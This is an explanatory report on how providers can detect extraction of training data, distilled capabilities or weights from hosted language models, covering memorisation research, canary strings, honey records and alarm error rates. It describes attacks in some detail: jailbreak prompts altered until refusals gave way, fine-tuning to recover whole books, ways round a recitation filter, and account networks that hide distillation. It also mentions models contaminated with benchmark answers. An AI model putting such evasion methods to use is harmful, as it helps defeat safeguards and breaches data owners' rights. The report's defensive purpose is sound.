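# Detecting attempts to extract training data or weights from deployed AI models

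## What can be taken from a deployed model, and where it can be noticed

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts a vast collection of text well. A model is deployed once people outside the development team can use it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send in text and get text back. A model offered this second way is a hosted model, and its provider can watch what customers do with it.

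Most individuals reach a hosted model through a web application. Companies and programmers tend to use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and charges them by use. Others buy access from a cloud platform or a reseller that passes their requests on. An API exposes only inputs and outputs, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, and the provider can log queries, study their pattern, authenticate users and limit how fast they send requests. For a direct customer, the log can include the prompt, answer, time, account, means of payment, network address and technical metadata about the request. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used several of these details to link fraudulent accounts.

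When access to a model is resold, the provider's logs contain less information about who is using it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes aggregators that automatically obscure their users' metadata, and premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers share. The provider may then see many users as a single customer.

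### Memorised text

Training-data extraction means getting a model to output text that it memorised from its training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights hold a passage in some form, from extraction, where the passage appears in an output. Some memorised text is never extracted. Researchers can measure two quantities, which *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls discoverable and extractable memorisation. To measure discoverable memorisation, they give the model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues word for word, which gives a rough upper limit on what could leak. To measure extractable memorisation, they act as an attacker who lacks the training data and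 count how much memorised text they obtain.

The first large study of the attacker's side is Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues' *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They drew 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. To find memorised passages, they looked for text that was much more predictable for GPT-2 than for a reference, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or an ordinary file-compression program. This comparison helps screen out text that is predictable for both, such as a phrase repeated fifty times, and keep text such as a stranger's telephone number, which is predictable only for a model that has memorised it. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates this way and, with the help of GPT-2's developers, confirmed that 604 were training text. Most were material such as news, licences and log files, but 46 contained names of individuals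 and 32 contained contact details, half of these belonging to private people. Some passages appeared in only one document of the training set.

Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce its training data, although chat models had at first looked safer. When they asked it to continue random snippets, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a copied passage of 50 tokens or more. A different way of prompting broke the model out of its conversational style, and it then emitted training text about 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they verified against nine terabytes of public web text. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised. As far as they knew, the attack worked only on that model, and they gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing.

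Their threshold of 50 tokens, about 37 words, has become the usual standard. They had compared the training data with news articles written after it was collected. They found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens and doubled that figure to be safe.

Researchers then turned to whole books. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening words of a book in August and September 2025, asked for the continuation, and kept asking. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers submitted randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. This is a simple form of jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Their best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are shown below, and the cost covers only the requests to continue.

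| Model | Altered requests until one worked | Requests to continue | Cost | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |

These are favourable cases. Most of the other runs recovered a tenth of the book or less, and a novel published after the models' training yielded nothing, as expected. The models are also old now. Extraction attempts can differ widely in how easy they are to spot in a log. Five thousand garbled versions of one sentence should stand out, but 171 polite requests for more text might come from any heavy user.

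Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on chosen examples, is another way to extract training data, and several providers sell it as a service. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial-grade models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books outside the fine-tuning data. They report recovering up to 85–90% of a book, with single verbatim runs of over 460 words. Cooper accepts the long runs but rejects the percentage, because it counts any match of five words, pools 100 attempts per excerpt, and may credit the model with phrases that were in the summary. Liu and colleagues do report controls against unrelated books, which put chance matches well below their results, but these controls would not catch leakage from a summary of the same book. Their own breakdown supports much of Cooper's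 criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as recovered were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. For a few books, though, the finding holds under a strict standard. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. Such extraction is hard for a provider to catch by filtering prompts for book text, because a plot summary need not contain any passage of the book.

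The dispute over match length also matters for detection, because a provider that scans answers for training text has to choose a length too. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of choosing too short a length. The open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed about 7.5% of ten-token passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data, and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore text the model could predict without having seen it, and a scanner set at ten tokens would raise false alarms over it.

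Extraction also wastes many queries. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), for many works one verbatim passage of fifty tokens may come with hundreds of non-verbatim outputs. Cooper and colleagues even found passages in Llama 3.1 70B that were far too unlikely to appear in any feasible number of queries, although their probability was still too high to explain without memorisation.

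### Capabilities

An attacker may want a model that does what the hosted one does, rather than its training text. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for language models, in which someone collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. The teacher's written-out reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn from it how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Unauthorised distillation uses the same procedure against the wishes or terms of the teacher's owner, so a provider cannot identify it from the technique alone.

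Training a student model on a stronger model's answers can improve it substantially. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that two students of 7 and 8 billion weights gained 29.8 and 49.5 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after fine-tuning on answers from a teacher of 397 billion. An experiment of this size needs only thousands of prompts; Libon and colleagues used 5,231. Copying broad skills takes far more, and the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 ranged from 150,000 to 13 million exchanges.

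Libon and colleagues distinguish the query budget, which is the total number of calls to the teacher, from the data budget, which is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. Good prompts are hard to write, so an attacker may send the same prompt many times and keep the best answers. This repetition helps the student but also leaves a pattern in the log.

The attacker ends up with an approximation of the teacher model, strong on the tasks the prompts covered and unpredictable elsewhere. It runs on the attacker's own machines, probably without the teacher's safeguards. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system to get it. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes operators who tried to obtain hidden reasoning purely by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

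### Weights

Weight theft gives the attacker the model itself. The direct way is to copy the files from the provider's machines, which requires no queries but moves a lot of data. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights (the size of the largest Llama 3.1, which Meta published openly) takes up about 810 gigabytes. By comparison, thirteen million answers of a thousand tokens each would total roughly 50 gigabytes, and they would leave through the ordinary customer interface, mixed in with other customers' answers.

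The other way to obtain weights is to calculate them from the model's answers. Each answer supplies an equation in the unknown weights, and according to Zhao and colleagues, exact recovery of a simple linear model takes one to four queries per weight. They judge exact recovery impractical for large networks, though researchers have recovered parts of such networks. Recovery depends heavily on what the interface returns. Many providers once supplied log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each candidate token, but Libon and colleagues note that many have restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

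### Where a trace can appear

Queries are the earliest place to look for extraction. A single jailbreak attempt can look odd, but most distillation prompts look ordinary on their own. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as a careful data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variants of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Calculating a model's weights also takes a long series of queries. Someone who steals the weights by copying the files leaves no trace in the queries.

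The provider has an advantage over an attacker seeking memorised text, because it holds the training data and can compare outputs against it. Google's recitation filter interrupted some of Ahmed and colleagues' runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, returning empty answers until the researchers found settings that avoided it. Output filters also lowered some of the Gemini scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Comparing outputs with the training data does not reveal distillation, because the student model's owner receives the same answers as a paying customer would. The provider can, however, put a hidden statistical or behavioural signature into its outputs, which a student model may inherit.

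Account data can link queries that look innocent on their own. It adds little when someone extracts a book, because the few hundred requests needed fit easily into one account, and the data only helps identify the account holder. Large-scale distillation is hard to fit within the limits of one account, and an attacker who spreads it over thousands has to pay for and coordinate them. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are then evidence that the accounts are connected. Attackers can counter this too. One proxy network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

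Monitoring the provider's own network is most useful for detecting the copying of weight files. Whoever copies them has to gain access to the storage and move hundreds of gigabytes out, and both steps can show up in access records and the volume of outgoing traffic. Extraction through the model's interface looks like normal service traffic on the network.

The last place to notice extraction is outside the provider's own systems. A rival model may give answers suspiciously similar to the original's or carry its watermark, stolen weights may appear on a download site, or someone may try to log in with a fake credential that existed only in the training data. These traces can appear even when a reseller has hidden the customer's identity. But they appear after the attacker has what they wanted, and a thief who runs stolen weights in private may never leave any.

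### Tripwires and anomaly detection

A tripwire is a planted item that no legitimate user should touch and that raises an alarm if anyone does. It may be a canary string, which is a unique, meaningless sequence placed in data so that it can be recognised if it appears later, or a honey record, which is a plausible but fake item such as a password or a customer entry. The defender does not need to know what an attack looks like. Legitimate users are unlikely to produce a canary string by accident, which should keep false alarms rare, but an attacker who never comes across the planted item will not trigger the alarm.

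Anomaly detection compares traffic with normal use and flags departures. For example, a query-pattern detector judges the distribution of a whole batch of queries, called the traffic window, and can catch an attacker who touches no bait. But it can also flag a legitimate customer with unusual traffic, such as a company testing its product with fifty thousand near-identical prompts. Marks don't fit neatly under either tripwires or anomaly detection. The defender plants them, as with a tripwire, but every legitimate user receives them, and they become evidence only when they reappear in someone else's model.

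### Alarms and their errors

Detection can alert a provider to an attack but, as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) stress in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, it cannot protect a model by itself. They contrast it with prevention, which makes an attack fail or yield less. Prevention can work without detection, as when a filter withholds a passage but nobody counts the refusals, so nobody learns that the same account has asked five thousand times. Proving afterwards that a rival model was derived from one's own, which Zhao and colleagues treat separately as ownership verification, requires stronger evidence. A suspicion may be enough to suspend an account, but a court or regulator will want to know how often the test flags a model that was not copied.

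Four numbers describe how well an alarm works. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are extracting something.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise one, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks, here 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 90 of 189, or about 48%, and it falls as attacks become rarer. All four depend on whether a case is an account, a query or a whole traffic window, and published figures use all three. A 1% false positive rate per account creates a very different workload from a 1% rate per query.

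A defender can limit the false positive rate in advance by testing the detector on cases known to be innocent. Cooper and colleagues do this for claims of memorisation, and the same reasoning applies to other detectors. The defender scores *N* innocent cases and raises an alarm only when a new case scores higher than all of them. A new innocent case of the same kind then has at most a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of setting off the alarm. Guaranteeing a rate of at most one in a thousand therefore takes 999 innocent cases, and one in a million takes 999,999. The guarantee fails if new customers behave differently from those in the sample, and it doesn't limit how many attacks the detector misses.

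## Canary strings in training data

People plant canary strings in training data for three purposes, which are often confused. A developer can plant one to measure how readily a model memorises text. The publisher of a test for AI models can put one in the test files so that developers know to leave those files out of training. A provider can plant one, scan the deployed model's answers for it, and treat its appearance as a sign that someone is extracting training data.

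Of the three uses, only the output alarm is meant to detect extraction. Its canaries have to stay secret, whereas a label has to be public so that developers can search for it. Developers have measured memorisation with canaries since at least 2018, including in commercial models. Labels are common, but several leading models can recite the best-known one, even though developers were supposed to filter out text containing it. No AI company appears to have reported running the output alarm on a deployed model, so the case for it is inferred from the memorisation measurements.

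### Measuring memorisation

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*. They take a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blanks, fill the gap at random, and add the result to the training data. After training, they compare the likelihood the model gives this sentence with the likelihood it gives every other version they could have inserted. Likelihood alone would be misleading, because any decent model rates "Mary had a little lamb" as more likely than a string of unrelated words, whether or not it trained on either.

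They sort all the possible canaries from most to least likely according to the model. The position of the inserted one is its rank, and its exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank)

The exposure formula compares the number of guesses needed to find a secret with and without the model. Guessing a secret drawn from *N* equally likely values takes about *N*/2 tries on average. Someone who follows the model's ranking, starting with the likeliest value, needs exactly as many tries as the canary's rank. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first count to the second, plus one bit to simplify the arithmetic, so each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed with the model.

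A nine-digit secret has 10⁹ possible values, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the secret ranks first, log₂(1) is zero, so its exposure is 29.9 bits, the highest possible. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is 19.9 bits. A canary that was not in the training data typically ranks near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

Carlini and colleagues ran this test on a small model trained on five megabytes of financial news. The inserted number, 281265017, ranked first out of a billion. The second-ranked number differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely under the model. A simple prompt would still not have produced the canary, because the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0. A user could have extracted it by typing the first few digits or by running a more thorough search. An output alarm responds only to text the model produces, so a canary can have the highest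 possible exposure and never set off the alarm.

Scoring a billion candidates is slow, so testers can score a random sample instead. A sample of a thousand alternatives can demonstrate only about ten bits, even if the canary outscores every alternative. To estimate higher values, Carlini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the sampled scores and extrapolated. Extrapolating is reasonable for comparing two training methods, but it gives weaker evidence in a dispute.

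They also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Canaries that appeared only a few times among more than a billion sequences had negligible exposure. A canary they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which ranked it in the top thousandth of the alternatives, but it was still far from extractable. These results helped Google limit how much the model could draw from any small group of users. Google later tested its PaLM 2 language model with injected canaries too.

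### What makes a model memorise a canary

Repeating a canary in the training data makes a model more likely to memorise it, but how much depends on the model and the rest of the data. Carlini and colleagues tested a translation model with 100,000 training pairs. After one insertion, their canary ranked in the top thousandth of possible canaries by likelihood, and after four the model had fully memorised it. In Smart Compose, a canary inserted 10,000 times reached the top thousandth but was not fully memorised.

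The best evidence on long training runs comes from copyright traps, which work like the fictitious streets mapmakers used to draw so that they could recognise a copied map. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues generated nonsense passages and inserted each one between 1 and 1,000 times into its own public-domain book. A partner team then trained a model of 1.3 billion weights from scratch on three trillion tokens, including these books. As in the GPT-2 study, the researchers tested for a trap by dividing the model's prediction error on the passage by that of a reference model, here Llama 2 7B.

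The table gives their results as AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen inserted trap as more familiar than a randomly chosen passage they left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Trap length | Inserted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
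| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The model trained on the books twice, so a trap in the last column appeared 2,000 times. Meeus and colleagues describe the best result as reliable detection, which seems generous, since the test still puts one pair in four in the wrong order. Traps with unusual wording were easier to detect. Among the long traps with 1,000 insertions, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to 0.8 for the least predictable. But the test needs the model's probabilities, and a trap that the test can detect may still be very unlikely to appear in an answer.

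Deduplication, which removes repeated text from training data, can destroy a canary that relies on repetition. Developers mostly remove duplicate documents, so a canary repeated within one unique book survives. Removing duplicate passages would eliminate it, though Meeus and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation at scale and can harm the model. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes fuzzy traps, which are canaries whose copies differ slightly so that exact matching misses them, but notes that a developer who knows about them could still target and remove them. A provider that plants canaries in its own model's training data can add them after deduplication, which makes its task easier than an outside author's.

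Larger models memorise more. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in a model's size raised the share of tested passages it could complete by about 19 percentage points. Meeus and colleagues found that two methods for recognising books in a model's training data, which had scored 0.86 and 0.88 on larger models in the original work, scored only 0.513 and 0.524 on their smaller one. Their model had also been trained on far more data for its size, so size was not the only cause. Meeus and colleagues tested only one model, but a larger one might well need fewer than 1,000 copies of a trap.

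Recent work at OpenAI suggests that memorization of a canary depends as much on the other canaries in the training data as on its own number of copies. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned open models on tasks such as rewriting emails and added canary emails that each ended in a random four-digit code. In one experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they mixed canaries that appeared 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times. Those that appeared twice had exposure clearly above chance, and the model could output many of those that appeared four times. When every canary appeared twice instead, exposure fell to chance level. The two runs also differed in their total number of canary examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, a developer who tested a mixed batch and then planted only the rare canaries would have overestimated how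 well the model would memorize them.

Timing also had a large effect. Models could memorise a canary more strongly if it appeared a few times near the end of training than if it appeared much more often near the beginning.

The largest effect came from whether the input already contained the code. When the draft email showed the code during training, the model learned to copy it into the rewritten version. Even after extensive repetition, it could not supply the code once the researchers removed it from the draft. When the draft hid the code during training, the model had to predict it from the rest of the email, and later recall could become reliable. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that one canary test shows the risk to other records. A planted string may also be useless as an alarm if the training example lets the model copy it.

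### Labelling data that models should not see

BIG-bench is a large collection of tests for language models, released in 2022. Its files contain a fixed hexadecimal string so that developers could exclude any document with that string from their training data. This matters because a model that has read the answers can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* describes how other tests built their own labels around the BIG-bench string, so that a developer who filtered for the original would also remove the newer tests. Bloggers writing about AI evaluations also added the string to their posts.

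The label works only if developers know about it and choose to act on it. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4, before chat training, both reproduce the string. The base version also recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested, which is much better evidence that it was trained on the tests than the string alone.

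Newer models reproduce it too. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reliably output the string, and concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad range of test data. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions that contain no test questions. Google has confirmed that it does not filter on canary strings and looks for the text of the tests instead. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* considers this weaker, because Google can search only for tests it has thought of, and would miss a blog post containing a model's worked answers or ornithologists discussing a question about hummingbirds. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagreed, arguing that searching for the questions finds copies that nobody labelled, though doing both would be better.

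Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces the BIG-bench canary string, even though Anthropic says in the system card, the report that accompanies the model's release, that it removed documents containing that string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic also says that unusual formatting let some test documents through its filters, which may also explain the string. Other documents that stayed in the data had no canary string, including rephrased questions and solutions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On one of these questions, the model's working led to an incorrect fraction, but it then gave the correct final answer, 237.

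Anthropic says it now adds canary strings to the transcripts it releases, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. It started doing this after an earlier Claude model absorbed details from a published paper about AI misbehaviour.

A public canary string is a poor sign of extraction. A user who enters it may have copied it from a web page, and a model that outputs it is repeating something anyone can look up.

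### From planted string to alert

No provider has described a complete output alarm, but all the parts are available. The provider would generate long random strings and store them in a register that few employees can read. Thirty-two hexadecimal characters give 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Nine digits are enough to measure exposure but too few for an alarm. A busy service might output a billion nine-digit numbers in invoices, telephone lists and code. If they were spread evenly, any particular canary would be expected to appear once by accident.

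The provider then adds the strings to the training data after filtering and deduplication. The results above suggest placing several copies of each string in different documents, late in training, and in positions where the model has to predict the string without copying it from earlier text.

Before release, the provider needs to find out which canaries the model can output. High exposure is a good sign but not enough, as the nine-digit example showed, so testers also have to run realistic extraction attacks and record which strings appear. Canaries that don't appear are of little use, because the alarm only goes off when the model outputs one.

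Once the model is deployed, a program searches each answer for every string in the register. This takes little computation because standard algorithms can look for thousands of strings in one pass through the text. If the service sends answers in small pieces, the program has to join them before searching. It should also look for fragments, so that it catches answers that break off partway through a string. Half of a 32-character string is still long enough that an accidental match is very unlikely.

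When a match occurs, the program checks whether the string was already in the user's prompt, an uploaded file or a web page the model had opened. If it was, the model may only have copied it. Otherwise, the program raises an alert that includes the account, time and conversation. An analyst can read the earlier requests, check whether the account has been collecting other memorised text, and rule out the provider's own testers.

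Such an alarm should have very few false positives, but it will rarely respond to distillation and cannot detect the copying of weight files.

### How many attacks would touch a canary

An output alarm misses any extraction that doesn't include a canary. Suppose a model has memorised 100,000 items that an attacker could recover, and 100 of them are canaries. If the attacker recovers items at random, each one has a 99.9% chance of not being a canary, so the chance of recovering at least one canary in *n* items is about 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

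| Items recovered | Chance of at least one canary |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | about 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Bulk extraction would therefore be hard to hide. At this density, Nasr and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT would almost certainly have recovered a canary, and the 604 passages recovered from GPT-2 would have had about a 45% chance of including one. However, detection would come late, since an attacker would recover around 1,000 items on average before the first canary.

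Planting more canaries makes detection more likely, but catching small extractions takes many of them. To have a 95% chance of catching someone who recovers only 100 items, the provider would need about 3,000 canaries among the 100,000 items. The model must have memorised all 3,000, so if only one in five planted strings can be recovered, the provider has to plant 15,000.

Real attacks don't sample evenly, because some memorised passages are far easier to extract than others. If the canaries are harder to extract than the text they are meant to protect, the table overstates how well they detect extraction. Testing before release is the only way to find out whether they are.

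An attacker who wants one particular record will almost never extract a canary. The researchers who asked models to continue *Harry Potter* from its opening words had no reason to look for a random string in another document. A provider could place canaries beside its most sensitive records, where someone who keeps asking for more text might extract one, but it has to guess in advance which records an attacker will want. A fake credential is more likely to attract such an attacker than 32 random characters.

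### Comparing answers with the training data itself

A provider could avoid the coverage problem by searching model outputs for any of its training text instead of a few planted strings. This would cover every memorised record, including the one a targeted attacker wants.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to checking a model's output against its training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, compares an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models with several trillion tokens of training text and returns exact matches within seconds. Its index lists positions in the training text, sorted by the text that follows each one, so the software can find a match without reading the whole collection. The institute built OLMoTrace to show users where an answer might have come from, but a provider could use a similar index to look for extraction.

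More fundamentally, exact matching misses near-copies. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2022) describes a filter that stopped a model from repeating any sufficiently long run of words from its training data. The filter blocked every verbatim copy, but the model still leaked the content in slightly altered form. Asking for a change of style was enough to get around the filter, and sometimes the original prompt worked unchanged because the model produced a near-copy when the filter blocked the exact one. An alarm that looks only for exact copies would also miss these near-copies. Looser matching catches more of them but also flags more innocent text.

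A canary alarm shares some of this weakness, because asking the model to put a space between all characters would defeat a simple search for the string. The provider can undo a few obvious changes before searching, and it has far fewer strings to compare, so it can use looser matching.

The other difficulty is that chat models reproduce existing text even when nobody is trying to extract it. In answers to harmless requests, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, up to 15% of the text can consist of snippets that already exist word for word on the web. Explanatory answers contain more of these snippets than creative ones, so a tutorial on setting up a web server would trigger a scanner more often than a satire about bad coffee. A snippet may be as short as 50 characters, or roughly ten tokens, so it can match by chance. A provider that raised an alarm at every match would flag many ordinary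 customers.

Raising the threshold to 50 tokens removes most accidental matches, but it leaves real matches that don't indicate extraction. A licence agreement, a famous speech or a standard block of code can match for hundreds of tokens because the user asked for it. The provider could ignore text that appears in many documents and focus on long passages that appear in only one or two, which are more likely to be private. It could also count matches per account, since a thousand unrelated long matches are much stronger evidence of extraction than one. Both methods would need testing on real traffic, and no provider appears to have published false alarm rates for such a system.

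A canary match needs much less interpretation than a match with other training records, so the two methods could complement each other. Canaries would give a few clear alarms, while matching would cover records that have no canary but would give many ambiguous alarms.

### What a hit proves

If a provider's own model outputs a canary, the provider already knows the string was in the training data. An alert on that output shows that a particular conversation brought out memorised text. It does not show the user's intent, since the user might be a curious customer or a security researcher.

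Finding the canary in somebody else's model raises the separate question of whether that model trained on the data. The usual tool is membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, for example by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this method cannot provide convincing evidence that a production model trained on a piece of ordinary text.

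They argue that the owner of a text, to accuse a developer of training on it, has to show that the false positive rate is low, meaning that the model would be unlikely to behave this way if it had not trained on the text. The direct way to measure this rate is to train the same model many times without the text. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and they could not afford the training runs.

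One substitute researchers have tried is to compare the text with articles published after the model's training ended, which cannot be in its training data. But newer articles mention newer events, so a model may predict an old article better for that reason alone. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this difference, but it restricts the test to a narrow period, and the developer may have collected the publisher's articles months before the cutoff.

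Another way to test whether a model trained on a text is to compare its predictions on the published version with those on unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drafts don't show how a model would behave if it had not trained on the text, because publication changes the rest of the web. In their thought experiment, J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally well have published *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the real book from the training data, the model would still predict the text better with "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

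A random canary avoids these problems. The owner draws a string uniformly at random from *N* possibilities, publishes it where people are unlikely to read it, such as in the hidden code of a web page, and keeps the alternatives for comparison. To test a suspect model, the owner ranks all *N* strings by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never saw the canary, directly or through other pages, the chance that the canary ranks among the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*.

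At most *k* of the *N* strings can occupy a model's top *k* places. If the model is fixed and independent of the draw, the canary is equally likely to be any of the *N* strings, so its chance of being in the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*. This holds however the developer trained the model, and nobody has to retrain it. The unused strings serve as controls, and they are certain to be of the same kind as the canary because it was chosen from among them at random.

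Exposure can also be read as evidence that a canary was in the training data. Exposure is −log₂(rank/*N*), so a canary that was not in the training data has at most a 2^(−*e*) chance of reaching an exposure of *e* bits. That chance is about one in a thousand for an exposure of 10 bits, and one in a billion for a nine-digit canary that ranks first.

The bound holds only if the owner draws the string at random, can prove when they did so, and chooses *k* before looking at the result. Testing many canaries also makes accidental passes more likely. If an owner tests 1,000 canaries at the 1% level, about ten will pass even against a model that saw none of them. The BIG-bench string would be poor evidence that a developer trained on the tests, because many other pages repeat it.

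The ranking test needs the model's likelihood for each alternative. If the provider withholds these likelihoods, an owner can try to make the model output the canary. Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as evidence, and estimate its false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. Nobody can count the plausible outputs exactly for ordinary prose, but the count is known for a random string of 32 hexadecimal characters, and is so large that even a billion attempts would have a negligible chance of success by luck. Extraction counts as evidence only if the prompt does not contain the string, since a model will repeat almost anything on request.

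Even a perfect result does not show how the canary string got into the training data. The developer may have scraped the owner's website, bought a dataset from someone who had, or trained on another model's answers that included the string. An owner who gives each recipient of the data a different string can at least narrow down which copy leaked.

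## Honey records and other decoys

A canary of 32 random characters is useless to anyone who extracts it, so a canary alarm works only if the provider scans its own model's answers. A honey record, such as a fake password, access key or customer entry, sets off an alarm when someone uses it. For example, if a provider plants a fake cloud storage key in its training data and a stranger later tries it, the storage company's logs show when the attempt happened and which network address it came from.

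This alarm can work where scanning the model's answers would fail, for example if an attacker asks for the text in a disguised form or copies the weight files and questions the model on a private machine. But it goes off later than a canary alarm would, and it never goes off if the attacker collects text without acting on it.

### What a good decoy needs

An attacker has to believe a decoy is real and want it. Innocent people and programs should have no reason to touch it. Someone has to watch for its use, and using it must do no harm. Bowen, Stolfo and colleagues at Columbia University drew up a similar list in 2009 for decoy documents meant to catch insiders.

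These conditions conflict. A file called "passwords" is attractive, but an experienced intruder may suspect a trap. A fake customer record that resembles the real ones is believable, but the sales team may try to phone the customer. To detect the use of a fake access key, the defender needs a live system that recognises it, and a mistake in setting up that system could make the key work.

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds fake tools to the tool lists of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in steps by calling software tools. It gives up almost all believability to avoid innocent use of these decoys. One is called `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, a name that no agent doing its normal work should choose.

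Language models have made believable fakes easy to write. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) tested 210 prompts for getting four models to produce fake log files, invoices, databases and other honeytokens, the usual computer security term for such planted data. It scored the output with its own metrics, which is weaker evidence than showing the fakes to attackers. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* argues that honeytoken schemes offer no formal guarantee that an attacker can't tell fake from real. For passwords, though, a way to measure how well attackers can tell them apart has existed since 2013.

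### Honeywords

Websites usually store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. Many passwords are weak enough to find this way. The thief then logs in as the user, and the login looks normal.

In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing 20 hashes for each user, one of the real password and 19 of fakes, which they call honeywords. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and looks for the result among the 20. If it isn't there, the login fails. If it matches, say, the fourteenth hash, the computer sends the number 14 to a separate, well-protected server called the honeychecker, which stores only the position of each user's real password. If the positions differ, someone has typed a honeyword, and the honeychecker raises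 an alarm.

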